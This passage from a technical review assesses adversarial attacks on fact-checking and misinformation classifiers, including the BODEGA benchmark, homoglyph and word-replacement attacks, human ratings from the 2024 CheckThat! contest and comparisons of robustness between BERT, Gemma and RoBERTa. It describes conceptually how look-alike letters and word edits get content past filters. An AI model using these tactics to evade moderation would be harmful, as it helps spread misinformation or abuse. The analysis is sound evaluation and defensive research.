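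A program could instead compare the drawn shapes of the characters. That would score good look-alikes better than poor ones, but the result would depend on the font.

### Meaning

Many attacks require a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement. Chiang and Lee tested how well this measure separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.98 for separating them from antonyms, but only 0.63 for separating them from synonyms of the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Word forms often have closer vectors than true synonyms do, so raising the minimum tends to keep the word forms and remove the synonyms.

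Comparing whole sentences doesn't reliably detect changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news reports and measured the similarity of the sentence vectors before and after. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set the minimum at around 0.85 or lower. Most attacks compare only the 15 words around each replacement. When Chiang and Lee compared entire texts, the similarity was even higher because the unchanged words made up more of the text.

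These limits are also weaker in an attack than on ordinary text. An attack tries many candidates and keeps one that fools the victim model and passes the filter, so it tends to find the filter's mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the constraints directly, searching for texts whose meaning has changed but whose similarity score is still high.

BODEGA uses BLEURT instead. Przybyła and colleagues chose it partly because its training included pairs of contradictory sentences, so it should detect when a small edit adds a negation. They report that its scores match human judgement better than those of BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. They also tried two other similarity models and found no clear winner.

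### Naturalness

A part-of-speech filter accepts "gargantuan" as a replacement for "great" because both are adjectives, but hardly anyone would call the acting in a film "gargantuan". Such a filter can also miss plain errors. TextFooler has one, but it still changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick".

Some attacks also check grammar, usually with the free program LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee tested it on 1,039 sentences in which it had found no errors. They put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors.

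Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Researchers take low perplexity as a sign of fluency. This favours attacks that get their replacements from a language model, so a replacement such as "1987" should pass easily. A homoglyph may fail because the rare tokens it produces are hard to predict.

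Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated jumbled strings of words as very acceptable, so they switched to a score based on a language model's probabilities, adjusted for length. In a small test, this score agreed well with people's fluency ratings for three attacks. It still gave some odd results. In one comparison, incoherent texts from the DeepFool attack scored closer to the originals than TextFooler's much more readable ones.

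### The correct verdict

Xu and colleagues argue that only people can judge whether an edit has changed the correct label. They point out that if attacks were allowed to change the label, one could beat a system that answers questions about dates simply by changing a number. The automatic check in *AtomEval* partly tests whether the label has changed for refuted claims.

An edit can change the meaning of a claim without changing its verdict, as when "Jamaica" becomes "Trinidad" in the claim about Bowie. But in fact-checking, an edit that keeps the meaning should also keep the verdict, because the same evidence supports or refutes both versions. A perfect test of meaning would therefore also catch any edit that changes the verdict. In some other tasks, an edit can keep the meaning but change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" in the input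 to a classifier that separates modern from early modern English.

An edited text can read naturally even if the edit has obscured its original label. In a study by Xu and colleagues, people rated 74% of short Yelp reviews edited by TextFooler as natural, about the same as the 72% for unedited reviews. But they identified the intended sentiment in only 69% of the edited reviews, compared with 86% of the unedited ones. Each group had only 50 texts, so small differences mean little, but the drop in correct labels is large enough to take seriously.

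### The BODEGA score

BODEGA combines a flip with two kinds of similarity. For an original text x and an edited text x*, the score is

BODEGA_score(x, x*) = Con_score(x, x*) × Sem_score(x, x*) × Char_score(x, x*)

Con_score, the confusion score, is 1 if the verdict flips and 0 if it doesn't. Sem_score is the BLEURT similarity, with any value outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end. Char_score is

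Char_score(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

where lev is the Levenshtein distance and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts in characters. The scoring ignores differences in spacing and capital letters, because many attack programs change these as a side effect.

"Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film" has 47 characters. Replacing the last "a" in "American" with a Cyrillic look-alike changes one of them, and so does changing 1986 to 1987. Taken alone, the claim has the same character score either way:

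1 − 1/47 = 0.979

BODEGA scores the evidence and the claim together, though. With the evidence for this claim, the text is about 260 characters long and the character score rises to 0.996. For the semantic score, BODEGA compares the old evidence with the new evidence and the old claim with the new claim, then averages the two results. If the attack changes only the claim, the evidence comparison scores about 1, so averaging halves any loss from the claim.

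The table works through both edits, assuming that each flips the verdict. The BLEURT values for the claim are invented.

| | Cyrillic "а" in "American" | "1986" to "1987" |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion score | 1 | 1 |
| Character score | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| BLEURT for the claim (invented) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Semantic score, averaged with the evidence | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| BODEGA score | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Correct verdict after the edit | Supported | Refuted |

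With these numbers, the edit that makes the claim false scores higher. This can happen because BLEURT processes text as tokens, like the victim classifier, so it may treat the disguised "American" as a different word, while "1987" is an ordinary token.

Results from the 2024 contest suggest that homoglyphs do lose semantic score this way. In the overview by Przybyła and colleagues, a homoglyph team's successful edits against one victim had an average semantic score of 0.89, although people judged that 99% of a sample preserved the meaning. The team also deleted some punctuation and digits, so look-alike letters may not account for all of the lost score. A word-replacement team's edits against the same victim scored only 0.05 lower, at 0.84, but people judged that just 7% of a sample preserved the meaning.

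Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring fact-checking edits that BERT-ATTACK made against the BiLSTM, and the real change to 1987 was among them. Eight of the edits were small typographic changes, mostly to punctuation, and another seven were synonyms, grammatical slips or minor changes of meaning. The other five, including the wrong year, changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. A high BODEGA score is therefore not enough to show that an individual edit is a valid adversarial example.

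An attack's overall BODEGA score is the average of its scores on all the texts it attacked, with each failure counted as zero. BERT-ATTACK averaged 0.57 on fact-checking, with a confusion rate of 83%, a semantic score of 0.72 and a character score of 0.95. An attack that flipped only 60% of verdicts, with semantic and character scores of 0.97 and 0.98, would also get 0.57. BODEGA therefore also reports the three parts separately, averaging the semantic and character scores over successful edits only.

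On fact-checking texts, the character score varies little among attacks that make small edits. The seven attacks in BODEGA that change individual letters or words all averaged between 0.94 and 0.98. An eighth, SCPN, which rewrites the whole text, averaged 0.33. Differences in the BODEGA score among small-edit attacks therefore come almost entirely from the confusion rate and BLEURT.

### Counting flips or scoring similarity

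The older way to evaluate an attack is to set a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts, then count how often the attack flips the classifier's decision while staying above that minimum. Przybyła and colleagues object that no one knows where to set the limit, especially for credibility, where a few words can matter so much. BODEGA instead requires a flip and then scores how similar the altered text is to the original.

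Suppose one attack flips 50% of the verdicts with edits that all have a similarity of 0.95, while another flips 90% with edits at 0.60.

| Evaluation | Careful attack | Careless attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flips with similarity of at least 0.9 | 50% | 0% |
| Flips with similarity of at least 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| Average similarity, with failures as 0 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

With a fixed similarity limit, the ranking of attacks depends on the limit chosen. Scoring texts by similarity avoids that choice, but it gives partial credit for edits that change the original claim, which should count as failures. A careless attack can therefore rank highest even if most of its texts no longer make that claim.

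A fixed limit is better for counting the usable edits an attack produces, if people have checked where the limit should be. A score is better for comparing attacks when no one has checked this. An attack can also raise its score by continuing to look for a closer text after its first flip, as BeamAttack does. Both methods are only as good as the similarity measure they use, and both would accept the change to 1987.

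### How loose limits inflate success

Morris and colleagues showed how much the choice of limit matters. They asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of film and business reviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The edits averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", while edits from the genetic attack averaged 2.70. LanguageTool found more errors after the edit than before in half of TextFooler's texts. People shown a mixture of real and edited film reviews classified them correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

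The team then looked for limits at which people would agree, on average, that the meaning was the same. These were a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the old and new sentences. Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's usual limit for words as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7. The team also rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error. Their stricter attack, TFAdjusted, uses the same search as TextFooler.

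The table shows success rates against BERT, in per cent. For each of the last three columns, the team removed only one of the three new limits.

| Task | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word limit | No sentence limit | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

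On SNLI, whose short sentences resemble FEVER claims, the attack's success rate fell by more than 90%. The limit on word vectors had the largest effect, and the grammar checker had almost none. On the three sets of reviews, people's average rating of whether the edits preserved meaning rose to about 4 ("agree"), though the team didn't collect ratings for entailment. People's accuracy at spotting edited film reviews fell to 58.8%.

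Loose limits had also made TextFooler's search look better than the genetic attack's, whose paper reported a lower success rate. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic search had a slightly higher success rate (95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones), but it needed over 40 times as many queries.

The success rates under strict limits aren't exact either. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often changes the form of a verb, because forms of the same word have similar vectors and LanguageTool misses many of the errors, so some of the remaining successes are ungrammatical. But the strict limit on word vectors also excludes many good synonyms, and an attacker with a better way to find them might succeed more often. The experiment shows that most of TextFooler's reported success depended on edits that people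 wouldn't accept, but BERT may still be vulnerable to more careful edits.

### What readers notice

Attack papers have seldom used many human judges. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed 15 of them. Three had none, and most of the others had fewer than ten. Their study had 378 participants and used over 3,000 texts, including the output of nine word-replacement attacks on reviews of films and businesses. Each participant first saw five original and five attacked texts, unlabelled and in random order, and judged whether each text was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

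The table shows the results for six of the attacks. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack.

| Texts | Given the correct label (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8 | 21.4 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 |

People suspected most of the attacked texts, but they also suspected about a fifth of the originals. They gave 28% of the attacked texts the wrong label and disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 percentage points of the errors.

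The results for BAE and CLARE show why naturalness and meaning need separate tests. People suspected texts altered by these attacks less often than those altered by TextFooler, but labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks choose words that fit the sentence, even if those words change its meaning. TextFooler's replacements were more noticeable but usually preserved the sentiment.

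Changing more words made a text look more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label. Limiting the share of words changed therefore helps hide an edit, but doesn't make people more likely to label the text correctly.

Clarity was closely related to suspicion. People suspected 86.8% of the attacked texts whose meaning they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest, close to the rate for original texts. Automatic grammar checks were a poor guide to the errors people noticed. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of attacked texts, while people reported them in about 40%.

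The participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study knew that a program might have replaced some of the words, and they were looking for signs of it. Someone scrolling through social media has no such warning and would probably notice less. The study also covers only reviews of up to 50 words, so its figures for correct labels don't carry over to claims. It leaves out character attacks on the grounds that people detect them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. That is reasonable for typing errors, but a good homoglyph looks the same to a reader as the character it replaces.

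Later research still uses automatic measures as evidence of stealth. Logical Hacking's *imperceptible black box adversarial perturbations* (2025), a blog post about an attack called SCALA, reports that SCALA changes fewer words and makes fewer grammatical errors than competing attacks on fine-tuned language models, while keeping semantic similarity high. Changing fewer words should make the edits harder to notice, if Dyrmishi and colleagues' results apply here. But none of these measures can show that the correct label is unchanged.

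### Do attackers need stealth?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that much of this effort is misplaced because a real attacker wants to get an understandable message past a filter and doesn't care whether readers notice the edits. One of their examples is a crude post that a filter would block. If a user puts a space inside the swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end, readers will still understand the post. PWWS, which is meant to be subtle, changed "toaster" in the same post to "wassailer", and the post no longer made sense.

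They therefore put fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries first among an attacker's aims. Making small changes and writing fluent text come second, and matter only when they don't interfere with the first three. They also think researchers should assume that an attacker sees only the filter's decision and has no special knowledge of language technology.

The ROCKET attack uses tricks that ordinary users know. It adds distracting words to the text, then inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters at random until the classifier's decision changes. On a set of hateful and offensive tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per text, compared with 56.8% and 139 queries for BERT-ATTACK. No attack in the comparison did much damage to a classifier of trusted and untrusted news articles, which was 99.2% accurate before the attacks. ROCKET succeeded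 against it 7.2% of the time and BERT-ATTACK 7.0%.

The argument is also stronger for abuse than for misinformation. An insult with an odd space in it still hurts because the target only has to understand it, whereas a false claim has to be believed. Dyrmishi and colleagues make this objection using a fake news story that got past a detector after an attack introduced the name "Donald Hobo", though readers would hardly take it seriously. Przybyła and colleagues add that people may ignore a post with strangely shaped letters, which the BODEGA score doesn't account for. Chen and colleagues concede part of the point, since they expect fake news to work better when it is fluent and looks natural.

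The two sides agree that an edit is useless if it destroys the message, so the change to 1987 fails by either standard. They differ over edits that readers notice but can still understand, such as typing errors, split words and clumsy synonyms. None of these studies measured whether such edits make people less likely to believe a claim. The effect probably depends on where the claim appears and who reads it. A misspelt word is normal in a casual post but damaging in text that imitates a news agency. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally copied document and don't mind that someone altered it to avoid detection, as long as they can read it. People who already want to share a false claim may be just as forgiving.

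## Measured success against trained fact-checking classifiers

Two studies measured how often character and word edits flip the verdicts of trained fact-checking classifiers. The BODEGA benchmark ran eight existing attacks against four classifiers. In the InCrediblAE task of the 2024 CheckThat! contest, six teams ran their own attacks on BODEGA's texts. Most attacks flipped most verdicts. Human judges in the contest then rejected about nine in ten of the flips from word replacement because the edits had changed the meaning, but very few of those from look-alike letters.

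### Eight attacks on four classifiers

Przybyła and colleagues trained BODEGA's victim classifiers for fact-checking on 172,763 FEVER claims with their evidence and attacked them on 405 others. Lewoniewski and colleagues used the same 405 texts in the contest and counted 205 refuted claims and 200 supported ones.

The smallest victim, the BiLSTM, has about 1 million parameters and was trained only on these claims. BERT and two versions of Google's Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, had already been trained on large amounts of general text. Przybyła and colleagues measured all four with the F-score, which combines the share of refuted claims that a classifier catches with the share of its "refuted" verdicts that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1. The BiLSTM scored 0.75, BERT 0.94 and both Gemma models 0.97.

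The table gives each attack's confusion rate as a percentage, counting any flip as a success. The last column is the average BODEGA score.

| Attack | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Average | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 86 | 77 | 83 | 85 | 83 | 0.57 |
| Genetic | 90 | 79 | 68 | 73 | 77 | 0.52 |
| TextFooler | 82 | 70 | 65 | 63 | 70 | 0.46 |
| PWWS | 82 | 69 | 63 | 62 | 69 | 0.48 |
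| SCPN | 75 | 90 | 51 | 50 | 66 | 0.07 |
| SememePSO | 76 | 64 | 62 | 58 | 65 | 0.44 |
| BAE | 55 | 51 | 51 | 55 | 53 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug | 58 | 53 | 9 | 6 | 31 | 0.26 |

With 405 texts, chance can move a confusion rate by up to about 5 percentage points, so small gaps between attacks mean little.

DeepWordBug is the only one of the eight attacks that edits characters. Its average of 31% is misleading because it flipped more than half the verdicts of the BiLSTM and BERT but fewer than a tenth of Gemma's. Przybyła and colleagues infer from the average that some verdicts change only when an attack changes a whole word, which describes Gemma much better than the other two. The BiLSTM uses BERT's tokeniser, so both models get the same unusual fragments when a word is altered. Gemma has a different tokeniser and was trained on far more text, which probably included many misspelt words. The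 experiment can't show which of these differences made it more resistant.

Fact-checking was as easy to attack as any of the benchmark's four tasks, as measured by BODEGA score. The best average score was 0.57 on fact-checking, 0.56 on biased news, 0.49 on propaganda and 0.25 on rumours.

### Getting a false claim accepted

Przybyła and colleagues also tested a targeted version of each attack, which succeeds only if it changes a correct "refuted" verdict to "supported". On fact-checking, the best attack scored lower on the targeted test than on the general one against all four classifiers.

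DeepWordBug flipped 53% of all BERT's verdicts but only 27% of its correct "refuted" verdicts, so most of its flips must have made BERT reject a true claim. For BERT-ATTACK, the rates were 77% and 62%. Both attacks probably succeed less often on "refuted" verdicts because damaging a word weakens the match between claim and evidence, and a poor match looks more like a contradiction than like support.

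SCPN, which paraphrases the whole text, had the opposite result. It flipped every correct "refuted" verdict from both Gemma models, but only about half of their verdicts overall. Since about half of the texts are refuted claims, the models must have kept nearly all their "supported" verdicts. They apparently label almost any SCPN paraphrase "supported". SCPN is still no use for spreading false claims, because its paraphrases do not preserve the claims' meaning. Their average semantic score was only 0.31.

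### Model size

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and more accurate models are not less vulnerable to attack, and suggest that smaller ones may sometimes be the better choice where attacks are likely. In the targeted test on fact-checking, the highest score any attack achieved was 0.59 against the BiLSTM, 0.41 against BERT, 0.50 against the smaller Gemma and 0.52 against the larger one. The score against the larger Gemma is 27% higher than against BERT, although Gemma is the better classifier.

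All four of these top scores come from BERT-ATTACK. The table shows the targeted BODEGA scores of the other attacks as well.

| Attack | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Genetic | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| PWWS | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| TextFooler | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SememePSO | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| BAE | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
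| SCPN | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Five of the eight attacks did worse against the larger Gemma than against BERT. Comparing the best attacks still makes sense, because a real attacker would choose the one that works. But BERT-ATTACK often changes what a claim states. When an edit turns a false claim into a true one, a good classifier should change its verdict, and a more accurate classifier will do so more often. BERT-ATTACK flipped 80% of the larger Gemma's correct "refuted" verdicts and 62% of BERT's. Some of that gap may come from Gemma correctly changing its verdict when the claim had changed. Przybyła and colleagues did not check any of Gemma's flips by hand, so it is unknown how much of the gap this explains.

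DeepWordBug's results support this explanation. Misspelling a word rarely makes a false claim true, and Gemma was by far the more robust model against this attack. TREPAT's rephrasings preserve meaning better than BERT-ATTACK's edits, and they also flipped fewer fact-checking verdicts for the Gemma models than for BERT.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either. BERT and Gemma differ in design and tokeniser, and Przybyła and colleagues trained Gemma by adjusting only a small part of the model. The two Gemma models are a cleaner comparison, but their best scores differ by only 0.02. Results on other tasks are mixed. BERT was also the most robust of the four victim models on propaganda and rumours, but on biased news the best targeted score fell from 0.57 against BERT to 0.31 against the larger Gemma. The results show that larger models aren't always more robust, but not that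 they are easier to fool with edits that preserve a claim's meaning.

### The best edits, read by hand

Przybyła and colleagues read 20 of BERT-ATTACK's best edits against the BiLSTM from each of the four tasks. The table sorts these edits by what they did. "Local" means that the edit changed the meaning of a few unimportant sentences in a longer text.

| Type of edit | Fact-checking | Propaganda | Biased news | Rumours |
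|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Typographic | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grammatical | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Local | – | – | 13 | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Only a large change of meaning counted as a failure, so 15 of the 20 fact-checking edits passed. In one biased news article, BERT-ATTACK changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo". Przybyła and colleagues counted this as a success because the rest of the article still carried the same message, but a one-sentence claim has no other text to preserve its message.

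The successful changes to punctuation suggest that the BiLSTM's verdicts depended partly on details that have nothing to do with truth.

The share of bad edits among all of BERT-ATTACK's flips is probably higher than 5 in 20, because the sample was the 20 edits that the automatic score rated best, out of about 350 that flipped the BiLSTM's verdict. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about a tenth and a half.

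### Six teams in the 2024 contest

The contest kept BODEGA's four tasks and added a fifth, COVID-19 misinformation in tweets. Teams attacked the BiLSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model trained partly on texts altered by BERT-ATTACK. The organisers revealed the RoBERTa model only a week before the deadline, which limited how far teams could tailor their attacks to it.

The official ranking averaged BODEGA scores over the 15 combinations of task and victim. OpenFact (Lewoniewski and colleagues) won with 0.75, and TextTrojaners, the team behind BeamAttack, came second with 0.71. SINAI (Valle-Aguilera and colleagues) came last with 0.35. But on fact-checking alone, SINAI's look-alike letters scored highest against both the BiLSTM and BERT.

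For the human ratings, Przybyła and colleagues drew 100 successful edits at random from each team's fact-checking attack on RoBERTa. They chose fact-checking because small changes there can alter the correct label. Six participants and six organisers rated the edits. One participant and one organiser compared each original with its edited version, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether the edit kept the meaning, changed it or made no sense. They also recorded their confidence, and a third person settled disagreements.

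The guidelines gave an example of each main answer. Calling Middle-earth a "fictional background" instead of a "fictional setting" kept the meaning. Replacing "real person" with "fictional person" in a claim about the comic-book character Carol Danvers changed it. The second edit also makes a false claim true, so a classifier that switched to "supported" would be right.

The confusion rate and the human ratings together give an estimate of how often an attack both flips the verdict and keeps the meaning:

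P(flips and keeps meaning) = P(flips) × P(keeps meaning, given a flip)

For MMU_NLP, the team of Roadhouse and colleagues, this is 0.68 × 0.96 = 0.65. The table shows the same calculation for every team's fact-checking attack on RoBERTa. Its figures are percentages, except for the BODEGA score.

| Team | Main edits | BODEGA score | Verdicts flipped | Flips that kept the meaning | Flipped and kept the meaning |
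|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike letters | 0.51 | 68 | 96 | 65 |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike letters, split words | 0.71 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| SINAI | Look-alike letters, deleted punctuation | 0.44 | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| Palöri | Words from a synonym dictionary or RoBERTa | 0.66 | 100 | 14 | 14 |
| OpenFact | Words replaced, inserted or merged | 0.80 | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| TextTrojaners | Words replaced or deleted | 0.82 | 100 | 7 | 7 |

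Ranking the teams by these estimates almost reverses their order by BODEGA score on this test. TextTrojaners falls from first to last, and MMU_NLP rises from fifth to first. The estimates are 50% or more for all three teams that edited characters and below 15% for all three that replaced words.

The BLEURT scores did not reflect this, averaging 0.82 for OpenFact's successful edits and 0.78 for MMU_NLP's. The contest rewarded high BODEGA scores, so teams that replaced words had a reason to choose ones that scored well on BLEURT and changed the victim classifier's verdict, whether or not a reader would accept them. A team that had to satisfy human judges might flip fewer verdicts but produce more usable edits.

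### Why the word replacements failed

Two of the teams examined their own failures. Lewoniewski and colleagues found that 15% of changes fully preserved the meaning, which is close to the judges' 11%. The organisers noticed that OpenFact's edits changed key facts such as times and places.

Of TextTrojaners' edits, 7% kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attribute the changed meanings to RoBERTa, which suggested words that fit the sentence regardless of the word they replaced. They suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. But some replacements were also absurd despite being grammatical, such as "pants" for "together" in a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together".

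Across all five tasks and three victim classifiers, Fazla and colleagues collected 6,503 successful texts. BeamAttack inserted "facts" in 559 cases, "advertisement" in 488 and "nazis" in 137. The search kept whichever words moved the victim's score most, so the classifiers had probably learned to associate these words with one label. About a third of the texts needed only one replaced word. In 44% of the single-word replacements that the team could compare, every word kept its part of speech, so a part-of-speech filter would have accepted them.

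TextTrojaners' search settings may have worsened its rating. Against the fact-checking RoBERTa model, the team kept 60 partly edited texts at each step and tried 80 options on each, compared with 10 texts and 30 options against BERT and the BiLSTM. Fazla and colleagues think the wide search brought in less suitable words. The edits from the narrower searches might have kept the meaning more often, but no one rated them.

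### How much weight the ratings can bear

The judges did not always agree. Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The organisers report 0.52, while Valle-Aguilera and colleagues give an average of 0.59. If chance produced 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 would mean the judges agreed on about 71% of the edits. People may differ over whether a word with a space in it still makes sense, so disagreement on that scale could noticeably shift TurQUaz's 62%, but it can't explain the difference between 99% and 7%.

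Each team's rating also rests on only 100 edits. Assuming the confusion rates are exact, the 95% range for the final estimate is about 61–67% for MMU_NLP, 52–71% for TurQUaz and 47–50% for SINAI, so either of the first two could be ahead. The ranges for the three word-replacement teams also overlap and together run from 3% to 22%, well below those of the teams that edited characters.

The judges assessed whether an edit preserved the claim's meaning, so they should have failed an edit like the one from "Jamaica" to "Trinidad", even though the claim about David Bowie remains false. Some edits that failed the human test could therefore still be adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they left the correct verdict unchanged.

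The ratings are also weak evidence of what an ordinary reader would notice, because the judges saw the original and the highlighted changes, while someone reading a post sees only the edited text.

### Two figures for SINAI

SINAI's place in the table is the least certain. The organisers report that SINAI flipped 50% of RoBERTa's fact-checking verdicts, but Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report 92%. The two sources agree to within about two percentage points on the other four tasks.

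Neither source explains the difference, but the entry that the organisers scored may have left out the search "with memory", which lets edits accumulate. SINAI's fact-checking attack used 43 queries per text against RoBERTa and 251 against BERT, where it flipped 97% of verdicts. The search "without memory" would need about 43 queries on its own. The character similarity score was also higher in the organisers' results (0.99) than in the team's own (0.97), which is consistent with the team's version making more edits.

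Human judges gave the 99% rating to edits from the entry that flipped 50%. Multiplying that rating by 92% would give 91% and put SINAI first, but if the additional flips needed many more altered letters and deleted characters, a smaller share of them might have kept the meaning.

The 99% reflects deleted punctuation as well as look-alike letters, because many of SINAI's successes on short texts came from deleting punctuation. A missing comma seldom changes what a claim means, so these edits can pass the human test without disguising anything. FEVER's claims have a very regular form, and a classifier trained on them may react to a missing full stop because it has rarely seen a claim without one. Social media posts are much less regular, so a classifier trained on them might be less sensitive to punctuation.

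MMU_NLP's result is better evidence that look-alike letters work, because its final attack used only those. In the team's own tests on BERT, Roadhouse and colleagues flipped 94% of fact-checking verdicts with replacement words from the language model Mistral and 73% with look-alike letters. They entered the look-alike letters because these had the higher BODEGA score, 0.55 against 0.47.

A stronger search would probably have raised MMU_NLP's 68%. TurQUaz flipped every verdict by combining look-alike letters with split words, though the organisers attribute many of its unreadable texts to the spaces inside words. TurQUaz's look-alike letters alone had flipped 97% of BERT's verdicts. If people judged those edits as favourably as they judged MMU_NLP's and SINAI's, more than 90% of attempts would both flip the verdict and keep the meaning. That estimate is rough because it combines different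 victims and different teams' edits, but it suggests that this kind of attack could exceed the 65% in the table.

### Edits to the evidence

All these rates come from attackers who could edit both the claim and the evidence. Neither study reports how many flips came from claim edits and how many from evidence edits, so we can't work out a rate for an attacker who can edit only the claim.

Many of the flips probably come from edits to the evidence rather than the claim. In the example about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, the claim makes up less than a fifth of the text. SINAI's searches start at the beginning, where the evidence is, and stop at the first flip, so they reach the claim only if every edit to the evidence has failed. Its 50% is therefore a particularly poor guide to what someone writing a false post could do. Attacks that rank words by importance may reach the claim sooner, because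 a word such as "only" can affect the classifier more than anything in the evidence.

Unlimited queries also raised the rates. With a limit of 50, BERT-ATTACK's confusion rate against BERT fell from 77% to 31%.

BODEGA's use of only two labels may inflate its results further. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's tests on disguised evidence, most of the changed verdicts became "not enough info", a label that BODEGA's classifiers lack. If they had it, some of the verdicts that flipped from "refuted" to "supported" might have changed to "not enough info" instead.

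### Repeat runs and later tests

Other researchers have reproduced BODEGA's basic measurements. When Lewoniewski and colleagues reran BERT-ATTACK on the 405 fact-checking texts, it flipped 78% of BERT's verdicts and 86% of the BiLSTM's. The original figures from Przybyła and colleagues were 77% and 86%. The close match makes a simple mistake in running the attack unlikely. But both groups used the same texts and the same trained classifiers, so the match doesn't show that another fact-checking classifier would be equally vulnerable.

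The 2025 paper by Fazla and colleagues isn't an independent replication either, because it comes mostly from the original TextTrojaners team and analyses the same attack on the same three victim classifiers. Its summary gives a success rate above 99%. BeamAttack did flip every fact-checking verdict, but its success rate across all five tasks was 97% by the team's count. The paper's human ratings come from the contest.

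*CAMOUFLAGE* reports results for four attacks, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler and CLARE, on four evidence-based detection systems. These results are a less direct check because the claims and victim systems are different. On three of the systems, none of the four attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time. On ClaimBuster, an early automated fact-checker, they succeeded 11 to 27% of the time. ClaimBuster was also the least accurate of the four systems, at 61% on unaltered claims. CLARE, which OpenFact had used to flip all of RoBERTa's fact-checking verdicts in the contest, succeeded 27% of the time on ClaimBuster and less than 4% on each of the others.

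The large fall has several possible causes. BODEGA gives its classifiers the correct evidence, in a form that the attacker can edit, while a complete system has to find its own. The systems in *CAMOUFLAGE* also differ in design from BODEGA's classifiers and were tested on claims from a different dataset. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

Despite the low rates, the four systems are vulnerable to the attack that *CAMOUFLAGE* introduces, in which language models rewrite the whole claim. It succeeded 97% of the time against ClaimBuster and between 20% and 40% of the time against the others.

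## Fact-checkers built on large language models

BODEGA's victim models, including the two Gemma models, learned from more than 170,000 examples how to label claims. A large language model can also label claims using only written instructions, called a prompt, that contain the claim, the evidence and the permitted verdicts. The model writes its answer as text. Some systems also let the model search the web for evidence.

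Small edits should have less effect on a prompted model than on a classifier like the BiLSTM. The prompted model has learned from far more text, including misspelt posts and many alphabets, so fewer altered words are missing from its training data. Larger models can also read a word that their tokeniser has broken up. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models maths problems in which every character was a separate token. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% when the problems were tokenised normally. The score of the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

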